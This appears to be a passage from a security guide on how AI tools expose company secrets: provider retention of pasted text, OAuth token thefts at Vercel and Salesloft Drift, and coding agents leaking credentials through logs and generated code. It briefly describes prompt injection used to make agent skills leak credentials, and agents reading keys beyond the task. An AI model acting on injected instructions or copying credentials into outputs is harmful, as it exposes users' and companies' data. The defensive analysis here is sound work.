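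Learning to spot an unreliable adviser depends on finding out that it was wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, gave participants 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each participant then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, participants relied on a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the inaccurate assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate one 38%.

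A good record also made a later falsehood more persuasive. In the first experiment, 24 participants had an assistant that was right four times in a row and then argued for a false answer. Their confidence moved towards the false answer by about 46 points on average. An attacker who took over a company's trusted chatbot would benefit from the same effect.

The questions were hard. Students who tried them beforehand got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing, so participants had good reason to want help. But security work often resembles the version without feedback. If the engineer makes a storage folder public so that a colleague can open a file, the problem looks solved once the colleague has access, and nothing on the engineer's screen shows that strangers can open the file too.

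The evidence from programming is more mixed. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) compared 44 professional developers' work with and without GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Copilot helped them write code that worked, especially on harder tasks. No one produced a fully secure solution with or without it, so trust in the tool can't explain all of the insecure code. Many developers did not realise their code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them that security mattered. But an earlier experiment, cited in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), found that developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more likely to believe it was secure.

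One problem is that people judge AI suggestions by unreliable signs of quality. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini, twelve participants said they trusted its suggestions because of the informative explanations, but wrong suggestions can come with them too. Twenty-four said they had checked the suggestions against their own knowledge or other sources. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) analysed 269 survey responses about tools that predict a programmer's next edit, and found that people often trusted an edit because it looked plausible, without checking its security. A flaw in the booking software could later expose every clinic's records, though insecure code is not a leak in itself.

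### Objections to the argument

As Meta said in its defence, a human colleague could have given the same bad advice. That is a fair answer to headlines about a rogue agent, but it doesn't show that people treat advice from the two sources alike. In the last of Jones and colleagues' experiments, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%, and a good record increased trust in the AI advisers more. However, the human advisers were other participants, and an engineer may well trust an experienced colleague more than a stranger in an experiment.

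A colleague also differs from a chatbot in ways the experiment did not measure. They may know how the company's systems fit together, and they have a reputation to lose if they guess. Their bad advice reaches the people who ask them, while a fault in a company-wide chatbot can reach everyone who uses it. Even so, Meta's defence points to a sensible precaution, which is that a second person should approve any change that would open sensitive data to more people, wherever the idea came from.

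Another objection, that we can learn little about staff in general from Lemoine, is correct. Of the many Google staff who talked to LaMDA, he is the only one reported to have found it a lawyer. In Cox and colleagues' study, beliefs about a chatbot's emotional capacity encouraged some participants to disclose more and discouraged others. None of the experiments tested whether someone who thinks a chatbot has interests would break a confidentiality rule for its sake. The case for worrying about chatbots as advisers is much stronger, and it does not depend on Lemoine. A company does not need to question staff about machine consciousness, since limits on access apply whatever they believe.

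Too little trust also has drawbacks. The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks in Lit and colleagues' study, and a participant who ignored it on principle could have ended up with a weaker password or an unencrypted disk. Developers who refused Copilot's help would have lost working code and, on that study's evidence, gained no security. Checking everything is slow, and people who must approve every trivial step may stop reading what they approve.

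*Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how users respond to compromised AI agents, recommends "calibrated friction" and training in which people experience attacks for themselves. Friction means making the user stop and check, which is most useful where a mistake would expose a lot and go unnoticed. The engineer can accept a suggested variable name at a glance, but before she follows a suggestion to make a folder public, she should check what is in it and who could open it.

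## What happens to confidential text pasted into a chatbot

Suppose the engineer at the booking-software company has a personal chatbot account. Text-message reminders have stopped going out, so she gives the chatbot a settings file that contains the API key for the messaging service. She also uploads a PDF of the design document for next year's product to get a summary before a meeting. The chatbot finds the fault and writes the summary. After she closes the tab, copies of both files remain in several places that her employer doesn't control.

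Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, divide the life of an exposed credential into five stages:

1. Introduction: a person puts a reusable secret where a model can read it, such as a message or a settings file.
2. Propagation: the software around the model copies the secret into chat history, logs, memory, generated code and error reports.
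3. Trigger: something brings a copy out, such as a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake by the model.
4. Execution: whoever has the key uses it to read, change or delete data, or to run up charges.
5. Persistence: the key goes on working from any computer, outside the account and the company it came from.

The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault that keeps keys out of the chat, and they tested that vault in the same paper. This gives them a commercial reason to dwell on the dangers of pasting, but the chain they describe is sound. They drew it for AI agents, though. With a plain chatbot, the trigger often doesn't involve the model, because a person who finds a copy of the text can read it.

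### Where the copies go

If an engineer pastes confidential text into ChatGPT, OpenAI keeps it on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the US and elsewhere. The conversation also goes into her chat history, which she can open from any device she signs in on. Anyone who gets her password can open the history too, and could search it for words like "key" without breaking into anything else.

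According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately from the chat, and deleting the chat does not delete the file. If an engineer uploads a design document as a PDF and later deletes the conversation, the document may still be in her file library.

Memory features make a copy that is easier to miss. They carry facts from one conversation into later ones so that the user doesn't have to repeat them. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) examined ChatGPT histories donated for research by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. For over 95% of the memories that ChatGPT saved, the user had not asked it to remember anything. The researchers checked this by searching the message just before each memory for phrases like "remember this" in several languages. They may have missed requests worded differently,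 but probably too few to change the overall finding. They were studying health information, not trade secrets, but memory features are also meant to keep facts about a user's work, such as that they are designing a self-booking feature for clinics.

The chatbot's reply can also contain the key. If the engineer asks for a corrected settings file, the chatbot may return the whole file with the key still in it, and she may save that version to the repository, where more people can read it.

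People may read the chat as well. OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors see consumer content to investigate abuse or a security incident, provide support, handle legal matters, or improve its models if the user has not opted out, and it logs their access. Google has reviewers read a subset of Gemini chats and, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. That protects the engineer's identity better than her employer's secrets, because a design document usually names the company. A reviewer is unlikely to see this particular document, recognise its value and pass it on, but both providers warn users not to enter sensitive or confidential information they would not want a reviewer to see.

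The engineer may also expose the key herself. ChatGPT and Gemini both let users share a conversation through a link, and anyone who has the link can open the page. If she sends a colleague the link to show how she fixed the reminders, the colleague can also see the settings file containing the key earlier in the conversation.

### What each provider keeps

How long the copies last depends more on the type of account than on the brand of chatbot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have separate terms for personal accounts, business accounts and the APIs that developers use to build a model into their own software. The table gives the default retention periods in early December 2026. The periods for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, come from *How long do you store my data?* and *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and the period for the Gemini API comes from Google's *Abuse monitoring*.

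| Account | How long the provider keeps the text | What can lengthen this |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Security or legal needs |
| Claude, personal | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 5 years, without the user's identity, if the user allows training; up to 2 years if automated checks flag misuse |
| Gemini, personal | 18 months, unless the user changes the setting | Up to 3 years if a reviewer has read it |
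| ChatGPT Enterprise | As long as the customer chooses | Security or legal needs |
| Claude for Work | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if automated checks flag misuse |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Features that store data until the customer deletes it |
| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Features that store data for longer; up to 2 years if automated checks flag misuse |
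| Gemini API | 55 days | Features that store files until they expire or the customer deletes them |

Text from personal accounts may also be used for training. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the company uses chats from Free, Plus and Pro accounts for training unless the user turns this off. From October 8, 2025, Claude's personal users had to choose whether to allow this in order to keep using it (Anthropic, 2025). Google uses Gemini chats to improve its models while a setting called Keep activity is on, and Microsoft lets users of the personal version of Copilot opt out. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data unless they opt in, and Google makes a similar commitment to organisations that use Gemini through Workspace, its office software.

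Staff can fall outside the business terms without noticing. An engineer who signs in to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with her own subscription gets the consumer terms, even if she is working on her employer's code. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow the company to use content from the API's free tier to improve its products, and reviewers may read it. Google does not use content from the paid tier that way. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting for training on material from the user's working environment, and turning off training in ChatGPT does not change it.

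If the engineer has opted out of training but gives a bad answer a thumbs-down, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation, including the settings file at the top. Anthropic keeps data attached to such feedback for five years.

Providers sometimes keep chats that users have deleted. When Gemini users delete their activity, Google still keeps any chats that its reviewers have read. A court can also suspend deletion. In 2025, during the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI fought the order and let only a small legal and security team access the data. But companies that had counted on the 30-day limit learned that a lawsuit between two other parties could override it.

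The strictest option is zero data retention, which keeps a customer's prompts and the model's replies out of the provider's logs. OpenAI offers it to approved API customers, though some features still store data. Anthropic does not normally allow it with its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts to these models for at least 30 days because some misuse only becomes visible across many requests, although eligible customers can get a temporary exemption. By default, none of its staff can read the stored prompts, and reviewers cannot alter the record made when they open flagged ones, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A company with secrets to protect may therefore have to choose between the most capable models and the shortest retention.

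### Will a stranger's chatbot repeat the secret?

When an engineer pastes confidential text into a chatbot, the model reads it as context for that one conversation, and reading it does not change the model. Anything the memory feature saves belongs to her own account. For a key she pasted to appear in a stranger's answer, as many people fear, the provider would have to use the chat for training, the key would have to survive any filtering, the new model would have to memorise it, and someone would have to write a prompt that brought it out.

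In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered word-for-word passages of training data, including people's contact details, from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Kenney and colleagues also cite research in which models reproduced secrets from their training data. But a model is more likely to memorise a passage the more often it occurs in the training data, and the engineer pasted her key only once. Her company may also have replaced the key by the time a new model comes out.

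A model is more likely to memorise text that hundreds of employees paste, such as a block of code that appears in every file of a product. Filtering may not help much. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company tries to reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, but source code need not contain any. Memorisation is also hard to reverse. Anthropic leaves a user's data in models it has already trained, even if she later deletes the chat or opts out. Microsoft promises never to share Copilot users' conversations with other users, but it trains on those conversations unless users opt out, so the promise is more reassuring about deliberate sharing than about memorisation.

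Other routes are more likely because they take fewer steps. Someone could sign in with the engineer's stolen chatbot password, open a link she shared too widely, or break into the provider. In June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets customers had stored on its Spaces service, and advised those affected to replace their credentials. Kenney and colleagues caution that this does not prove the intruder took or used every secret.

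The engineer might also publish code that the chatbot wrote with the key still in it. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, counted about 23.8 million secrets in changes made to public GitHub repositories in 2024, 25% more than the year before. The company counts whatever its detectors recognise as a secret, so the total may include keys that no longer worked, and it is unknown how many passed through a chatbot. Even so, accidental publication is very common, and it is a much more pressing concern for a security team than memorisation.

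### Why a key and a design need different responses

Once the company revokes the key, every copy stops working, including the copies nobody has found, so it no longer matters whether the provider deletes the chat in 30 days or keeps it for five years. The possible damage depends on how long the key worked after the engineer pasted it and what it gave access to. Before then, a thief could have sent messages to patients in the clinics' names, or perhaps read old ones.

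Companies are often slow to replace leaked keys. Kenney and colleagues cite a finding by Meli and colleagues that many secrets in public repositories were still valid long after they were published. One likely reason is that replacing a key can break whatever depends on it. Another is that the person who pasted it may not want to explain. The engineer might delete the chat and think she has solved the problem, but the key would still work for anyone who had already copied it.

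Unlike the key, the design document can't be revoked, so the company can only delete the copies it knows about. But the design stops being confidential at launch, so the company only needs to keep it from rivals until then. If the launch is a year away, promptly deleting both the chat and the file from ChatGPT would normally remove OpenAI's copies long before it. A Gemini chat on the default setting would stay on Google's servers for 18 months, until after the launch. Clinic records would be worse than either the key or the design, because the company can't revoke them or wait for them to become public.

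### How often staff do this

In the best-known case, Samsung engineers put source code and confidential documents into ChatGPT in 2023. The OECD's *Samsung Data Leak Caused by Employee Use of Generative AI Tools*, a machine-written summary, treats this as a leak because the material was on servers outside Samsung's control. It doesn't mention any outsider obtaining the material from those servers. In May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had temporarily banned generative AI tools on company devices. The ban could prevent further copies but not recover existing ones. A company today would not need such a broad ban, because it can give staff business accounts that keep their text out of training by default.

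It is hard to say how common such pasting is now, because most of the figures come from companies that sell software to stop it. The most quoted figure, 77%, circulates in two versions. The OECD's *Widespread Corporate Data Leaks via ChatGPT Use by Employees*, also machine-written, credits LayerX, a security vendor, with finding that 77% of employees paste sensitive company data into generative AI tools. Tom's Guide's *Employees are unknowingly leaking company secrets through ChatGPT, new report warns* instead gives 77% as the share of AI interactions that involve "real company data", and its figure seems to come from a different vendor, Cyera.

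The OECD version is about people, while the Tom's Guide version is about conversations, and "real company data" might include the text of a press release. The article also reports that nearly half of employees at large companies use generative AI at work, in which case 77% of all employees cannot be pasting secrets into it. The OECD figure might make sense as a share of the employees who use AI, but the summary does not present it that way.

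LayerX also found in 2025 that 67% of AI interactions took place on personal accounts, where the company cannot see them and the provider may train on them. This figure, from the same article, is more useful to the engineer's employer, but it is a share of interactions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

Such figures shouldn't be added together, because they measure different things and can overlap. Browser-monitoring vendors can count what people paste into web pages, data-loss prevention vendors count text that matches their rules, and GitGuardian counts strings in public code. The engineer's settings file could appear in all three counts if she pasted it into a chatbot and later published it. Vendors that monitor workplaces also collect data mainly from their own customers, who may have bought the software because they already had a problem. A detection isn't always a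 breach, because the software may have blocked the paste, or the text may have gone to a provider whose contract requires it to protect the text.

Zaman and Hoque provide independent evidence of what people type into chatbots, although their participants donated personal chat histories, not work ones. They used a language model to grade 179,057 conversations and found personal health data in 21.31% of them, but a high or extreme privacy risk in only 3.62%. Counts of "sensitive" company data probably mix trivial and serious cases similarly. The engineer's employer could learn more from its own network records, which can show how many staff visit unapproved chatbots.

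## Connecting an AI tool to a work account

An engineer who pastes a file into a chatbot discloses that one file. If she connects an AI tool to her work Google account, the tool can fetch files itself, and it may still be able to do so months after she has stopped using it. Suppose she needs slides for a meeting and finds an AI tool that builds presentations from existing documents. She clicks "Connect Google account", and the OAuth process runs like this:

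1. The tool sends her browser to Google with the tool's ID and a list of the scopes it wants.
2. Google asks her to log in with her password and the code from her phone, unless she has already done so. It then shows a consent screen that names the tool and describes the access it is asking for.
3. She clicks "Allow". Google issues a one-time code, which the tool's servers exchange for an access token and usually a refresh token as well.
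4. The tool's maker stores the tokens on its own servers, alongside those of its other users.
5. The tool sends the access token with every request and uses the refresh token to renew it, without asking her again.

Nobody else at her company takes part in this unless an administrator has arranged it.

The scopes can be much broader than the task. Google's list of high-risk scopes for its office software includes reading all of a user's mail, sending mail in their name, and reading every file in their Google Drive. Making slides from one document would require only permission to open the files a user picks, which is not on the list. But a tool that can search the whole Drive is more useful, so its maker has a reason to ask for broader access. The consent screen shows the engineer what the tool would be able to read, but not how well its maker protects the tokens.

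A thief who copies these bearer tokens from the maker's servers starts at step 5, so Google never asks for the code from her phone. Changing her password may not help either, because an application's access can survive the change, as the security vendor Trend Micro points out in *The Vercel Breach* (2026). The refresh token is more valuable than the access token, which soon expires. Using the refresh token may also require the secret that identifies the tool to Google, but the thief may well find that on the same servers.

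### From one employee's grant to Vercel's customers

Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications for other businesses, disclosed a breach of this kind on April 19, 2026. The breach began at Context.ai, which had launched an AI Office Suite for consumers in June 2025. The suite's agents built documents, presentations and spreadsheets, and one feature let them act in a user's other applications. Vercel was not a customer, but Context.ai says in its *Security Update* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

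The intruder wanted environment variables, the settings a program reads when it runs. These often include database passwords and API keys. If the booking-software company hosted its product on Vercel, they could include the password to its patient records. Vercel closed the incident on October 16. Its bulletin (2026) and the statement from Context.ai together describe five steps in the attack, each of which a different control could have stopped.

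1. The employee connected the tool to a Vercel Google account. Vercel's settings appear to have allowed this, according to Context.ai. If an administrator had required approval for new applications, Google would have blocked the grant until someone reviewed it.
2. In March, an intruder got into Context.ai's cloud servers and probably copied users' tokens. Vercel had no control over those servers. Context.ai could have revoked every token they held as soon as it found the intruder.
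3. The intruder used the employee's token to take over their Google account. Narrower scopes would have left the token with less power. Tying it to Context.ai's own machines could have made a copy useless elsewhere.
4. From the Google account, the intruder got into the employee's Vercel account and then into Vercel's internal systems. A login check that did not depend on the Google account, such as a physical security key, might have stopped this. Least privilege would have limited what the employee's account could open.
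5. The intruder listed and decrypted customers' environment variables that were not marked "sensitive". Vercel stores sensitive ones in a form that nobody can read back, and it found no evidence that the intruder had obtained any of those.

The third link is the least well explained. A token normally lets its holder act only within its scopes, which gives less access than logging in as the user. An intruder with access to someone's mail could request a password reset from another service and read the reset message, but neither company has said whether this happened.

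Context.ai noticed the intrusion in March. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the servers and the consumer product. It did not learn until April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably taken tokens. Shutting down a product does not cancel stolen tokens, because Google keeps accepting them until they expire or someone revokes them.

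The intrusion may have started with malware on a Context.ai employee's computer. CyberScoop's *Vercel's security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats* reports that Hudson Rock, a security vendor, found that Lumma Stealer had infected the computer in February after the employee searched for ways to cheat at Roblox. It also reports that Vercel and Context.ai each put at least some of the blame on the other. Each was partly right, because Context.ai lost the tokens and Vercel's settings let one employee give an outside company broad access to a work account.

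Vercel's customers had made neither mistake, and many had probably never heard of Context.ai. They could have marked their secrets as sensitive, but Trend Micro notes that the setting was off by default, so developers had to remember it for every new password or key. Vercel's chief executive said that the company encrypted all customer variables, but encryption did not protect those not marked sensitive, because Vercel's systems could decrypt them for anyone with the right internal access. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the day after the disclosure, Vercel said it would make new variables sensitive by default. The new default should help more than asking customers to be careful.

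The bulletin does not give the number of customers affected. Vercel first identified a "limited subset" and later a small number of additional accounts. Someone using the name of the extortion group ShinyHunters offered the stolen data for $2 million, but an analyst at Google thought they were probably an impostor. One customer said that on April 10, nine days before Vercel's disclosure, OpenAI had warned them of a leaked API key that had never existed outside Vercel. If that is right, someone had exposed at least one stolen key before customers knew to replace theirs. This is a single report, however, and Trend Micro cautions that it does not prove Vercel knew of the breach by then.

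### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Thieves had exploited the same weakness on a much larger scale in August 2025. Drift, a product of the sales-software company Salesloft, is an AI chat agent that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these businesses connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. They had chosen Drift as a supplier, so an approval rule like the one Vercel lacked would not have kept it out.

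From March to June 2025, an intruder had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. Google analyst Tyler McLellan said in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that one token stolen from Salesloft was enough to reach the tokens of any organisation linked to Drift.

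The same article has the most authoritative count of victims. Austin Larsen, another Google analyst, put it at "over 700 potentially impacted organizations". His figure is best understood as the number of organisations exposed to the thieves, because an organisation could have its token stolen without losing any data. Salesforce spoke of a "small number of customers", which is hard to reconcile with Larsen's figure or with the account of Cloudflare, one of the victims, which wrote of hundreds of affected organisations.

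*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thieves exported large volumes of data from Salesforce between August 8 and at least August 18, including records of users, accounts, sales opportunities and support cases. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to Amazon's cloud service and Snowflake, a data-storage company. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20. Salesloft at first said that only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce were affected, but on August 28 Google confirmed that the thieves had also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. CyberScoop reported that Drift could connect to 58 outside tools. Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, advised customers to treat all of those connections as potentially compromised.

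Cloudflare (2025), an internet security and delivery company, gives the fullest account from a victim. A thief used the stolen Drift credential to log in to Cloudflare's Salesforce system on August 12, then spent several days learning how much data it held and how fast they could copy it. On August 17, they copied the text of Cloudflare's customer-support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare reconstructed what happened from the remaining logs. Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens on August 20 but did not notify Cloudflare until August 23.

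Cloudflare does not ask customers to put credentials in support cases, but some had done so. Cloudflare searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all. It saw no suspicious use of them. The Drift credential gave access to Cloudflare's records in Salesforce, and through them to the accounts of any customer who had left a working token in a support case.

### Why the stolen token failed at Okta

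Okta, which sells login software, also used Drift, and the thieves tried to use its token. They failed because Okta had configured Salesforce to accept the token only from an approved range of network addresses. Okta says in *The Salesloft incident* (2025) that this restriction was the most important control in preventing a breach. Okta has a commercial interest in this account, but the control is a Salesforce feature, and Okta's logs recorded the attempts coming from addresses outside the range.

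Zscaler, a cloud-security company, had no such limit. It stopped using Drift in July for reasons unrelated to security but left the token active, planning to retire it by the end of August once it was sure nothing still depended on it. The thieves used the token before then, and obtained customers' names, business contact details and product licences, along with the text of some support cases, according to CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks*. Revoking the token in July would have prevented the theft, but might have broken something that nobody remembered was using it.

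Address limits take effort to set up. The maker of the connected tool has to publish the addresses it uses, as Drift had, and the service holding the data has to be able to enforce the limit, which many services cannot do. Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, said the work can take days or weeks of testing. Okta also routes all staff through a company network so that employees' own logins come from known addresses.

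Bradbury also wants services to bind each token to the program that requested it. One method is Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), in which the program signs every request with a private cryptographic key and the service rejects any token that arrives without the right signature, so a copied token is useless on its own. However, the program and the service both have to support DPoP, so a customer cannot switch it on alone. It also works only if the tool's maker keeps the private key somewhere safer than the tokens, because an intruder who can copy both can sign requests.

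Attackers have since repeated the Drift method. In autumn 2025 they stole tokens from Gainsight, whose software helps companies manage customer relationships. Okta, also a Gainsight customer, says in *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) that its limits protected it again and that more than 200 organisations had tokens exposed. In June 2026, a breach at Klue, a market-intelligence company, exposed customers' Salesforce data. Poireault (2026) reports in *Klue Breach Enables Hackers to Compromise Cybersecurity Firms* that at least five cybersecurity firms confirmed they were affected. If security companies keep losing data this way, an ordinary employer should not rely on choosing its suppliers well to keep its data safe.

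### What an administrator can control

Google Workspace, which Vercel's employee connected to Context.ai, lets administrators approve applications, restrict what data each one can read, and remove old ones. By default, however, staff can sign in to any outside application, and the application can request any data that the administrator has not restricted.

The administrator can instead block every unreviewed application, or let it see only a user's name, email address and profile picture. Staff can then request the applications they want. The engineer would have to wait for an answer before making her slides, and if the wait is long she may paste the document into a personal chatbot account. A company that requires approval needs someone to answer requests quickly, ideally within a day. The decision on a request applies to everyone in her part of the organisation, so her colleagues would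 not have to ask again.

Approval is much better at reducing the number of suppliers that hold a company's tokens than at picking safe ones. Drift passed Zscaler's security questionnaire, and Zscaler's security chief, Sam Curry, guessed that it had passed hundreds or thousands of others. Google's "verified" badge shows that an application has met certain policies, but attackers could still break into the maker's servers.

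Restricting scopes limits the damage when a supplier fails. An administrator can block the high-risk scopes for Gmail, Drive and Chat in applications the company has not marked as trusted, while still letting people share files they pick themselves. For a reviewed application, the administrator can list the scopes it may request. The engineer could still make her slides, but she would have to choose each source document, and an assistant that finds documents by searching her Drive would not work. That is a real loss, because people often connect an assistant so that it can search their files.

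The change can also be abrupt. When an administrator restricts a service, Google revokes the tokens of any application that uses it, and the application stops working, unless the company has marked that application as trusted. The engineer's scheduling app might fail without explanation. To avoid this, the administrator should first check which applications people use and warn those who will lose one.

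Google provides a list of the applications that have accessed company data, showing how many people use each one and which scopes it has requested. At Vercel, someone reading such a list might have noticed an office tool with broad access and only one or two users. A company can also use the list to find grants it no longer needs, like Zscaler's. *Microsoft introduces security upgrades to tackle ShinyHunters* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Microsoft added similar oversight of connected applications in July 2026, in response to attacks by ShinyHunters.

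An expiry rule removes old grants without relying on anyone to review the list. The rule has to end the grant itself, because short-lived access tokens offer little protection if a tool can keep renewing them. If grants ended after 90 days without use, hardly any staff would notice. Ending every grant after 90 days would be safer, but people would have to reconnect tools they use daily, and an overnight job could fail with nobody there to click "Allow". People who see the consent screen that often may also stop reading it. For most companies, the better compromise is to expire unused grants automatically and have someone review active grants with high-risk scopes a few times a year.

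## How AI agents leak or misuse credentials without an attacker

An AI agent can expose a credential, or do damage with one, during ordinary work, without an intruder like those behind the thefts at Context.ai and Drift. Suppose the engineer at the booking-software company asks a coding agent on her laptop to find out why the clinics' reminders go out an hour late. The agent has to read the code, run it and look at the results. She doesn't give it a password, but it can probably reach several as soon as it starts.

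### Where an agent finds credentials

The agent runs under her login and so, as Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* points out, with her file permissions and credentials. It can find those credentials in four main places:

- **Environment variables.** A program normally passes these settings on to any program it starts. If the engineer set the messaging service's API key that morning to run a test, an agent started from the same window has the key too.
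- **Configuration files.** Many projects keep their passwords in a file named .env. Developers usually tell git, the program that manages the repository, to leave this file out. That keeps it from being shared with the code, but any program on the laptop can still read it.
- **The home directory.** This is the engineer's personal folder, where tools for Amazon's cloud service and for logging in to servers often store their keys. The keys may belong to other projects that have nothing to do with reminders.
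- **Instructions.** Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and some developers write keys into it. Radware's *The New .env* found such files in public repositories, with keys for Google's AI services the most common and passwords to live databases among the rest. In two-thirds of the repositories that leaked a credential this way, the key appeared in none of the project's other documentation. Radware is a security vendor, but that detail suggests that developers think of the file as a private note to the agent.

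The engineer could already read all of this herself, but an agent may read a dozen files where she would open one. Whatever it reads goes to the company that runs the model.

### Logs that enter the conversation

Programmers often look for faults by making a program print what it is doing, which is called debug logging. If a script cannot log in to the messaging service, the engineer might add a line that prints the token to check that it is the right one. When she runs the script herself, the token appears on her screen and scrolls away. But when an agent runs it, the software around the model adds the printed text to the context, because the model needs the output to determine whether the script worked. The token may then stay in the saved conversation, and the agent may repeat it in a summary or an error report.

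Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, looked for leaks of this kind in agent skills. A skill is an add-on that combines written instructions for the model with scripts for it to run. The researchers took a snapshot of SkillsMP, a marketplace for skills, on February 12, 2026, and drew a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills there. They narrowed the sample in three stages:

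1. They searched the instructions and code for signs of risky credential handling, such as a password passed to a print command. This left 3,156 skills.
2. They ran each of these with Claude Code on an isolated test machine stocked with fake credentials, which carried a marker so that any leak could be traced to one skill. Each skill ran three times on an ordinary task and three times on material containing a hidden malicious instruction. Suspicious behaviour appeared in 1,427.
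3. Three of the researchers reviewed those by hand. They cleared 907, because sending the credential was a declared and necessary part of what the skill did.

The remaining 520 skills, 3.1% of the sample, had 1,708 issues. The researchers judged 83 of the skills malicious and 437 careless. Logging and similar output accounted for 1,007 of the 1,371 issues in the careless skills, or 73.5%. One skill for Google's office software printed both the access token and the more valuable refresh token.

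Of the 437 careless skills, 237 leaked the fake credential in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the researchers counted them because they leaked it when they read the malicious instruction. The other 200 leaked it in at least two ordinary runs. They make up about 1.2% of the sample, which is a better estimate than 3.1% of how many skills regularly leak by accident. Chen and colleagues also state that 89.6% of the 520 skills leak during normal execution, which is hard to reconcile with their sorting.

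The true share could be higher than 1.2%, because the code analysis lost track of a credential if the script copied it into another variable, and each test run stopped after two minutes. The sample also came from a single marketplace, and the figure counts every skill equally, although a leaky skill matters more if thousands of people install it.

A token in an agent's context has been exposed but not stolen, much like a key that someone pasted into a chatbot. The difference is that the engineer may not know the token is there, and so may have no reason to replace it. The researchers recommend that agent software remove anything recognisable as a credential from printed output before it reaches the model. This would work well for API keys with a standard format, but less well for a database password that looks like an ordinary word.

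### Keys written into code

In 107 of the skills, the developer had written a credential directly into the code or accompanying files. Even after developers removed the credentials from their repositories, more than 50 independent copies made by other people still contained them.

An agent can make the same mistake. Endor Labs, also a security vendor, explains in *Secrets in AI-Generated Code* that models learned from code with secrets written into it and will often paste in a key to keep an example working. They can also copy a live token from the .env file into new code, which defeats the purpose of keeping that file out of the repository. If the engineer commits the code (saves it to the repository), the key stays in the repository's history even if she later deletes it.

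In 2025, 3.2% of public commits made with Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all public commits on GitHub, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*.

It does not follow that Claude Code caused the extra 17, because the two sets of commits probably differ in other ways:

- **The people.** The number of active developers on GitHub grew by a third in 2025, to nearly 22.8 million, as GitGuardian reports. Newcomers who have never learned how to store a key may be especially likely to build things with an AI tool.
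- **The projects.** A program that calls an AI service needs a key for it, while a commit that corrects a spelling mistake has nothing to leak. GitGuardian found about 1.28 million leaked secrets for AI services in 2025, 81% more than the year before.
- **The size of each commit.** An agent may put more code into one commit than a person would. It could then leak more often per commit even if it leaked no more often per line.

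GitGuardian warns that the gap "should not be read as a simple tool failure", because developers remain in control. The warning is more persuasive because GitGuardian profits from concern about leaks. The comparison could understate the difference, since the 1.5% covers all public commits, including those made with Claude Code and other AI tools. A fair test would compare the same developers doing similar work with and without the agent.

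A security team needs to plan for the number of leaks, whatever their cause. If an agent lets the engineer's team make 2,000 commits in the time 1,000 used to take, the same rates would give 64 leaks instead of 15. The company's repository is private, so most of those keys would reach only colleagues. But anyone who later got into the repository, as the intruder at Salesloft did, could read all of them.

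Some credentials reach a repository through a safety feature. Claude Code can ask the user to approve a command before it runs, with a "don't ask again" option that saves the approval. If the command contained a password, the saved approval contains it too. *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub* (Smith, 2026) reports that Apiiro, a security vendor, found 2,539 different secrets exposed this way in 1,994 repositories. A security practitioner at ironPeak describes committing a file in which an AI coding tool had saved his approved commands, including database passwords, in the project folder. Such leaks can happen without the model doing anything wrong, and a better model would not have prevented these.

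### Screenshots in public repositories

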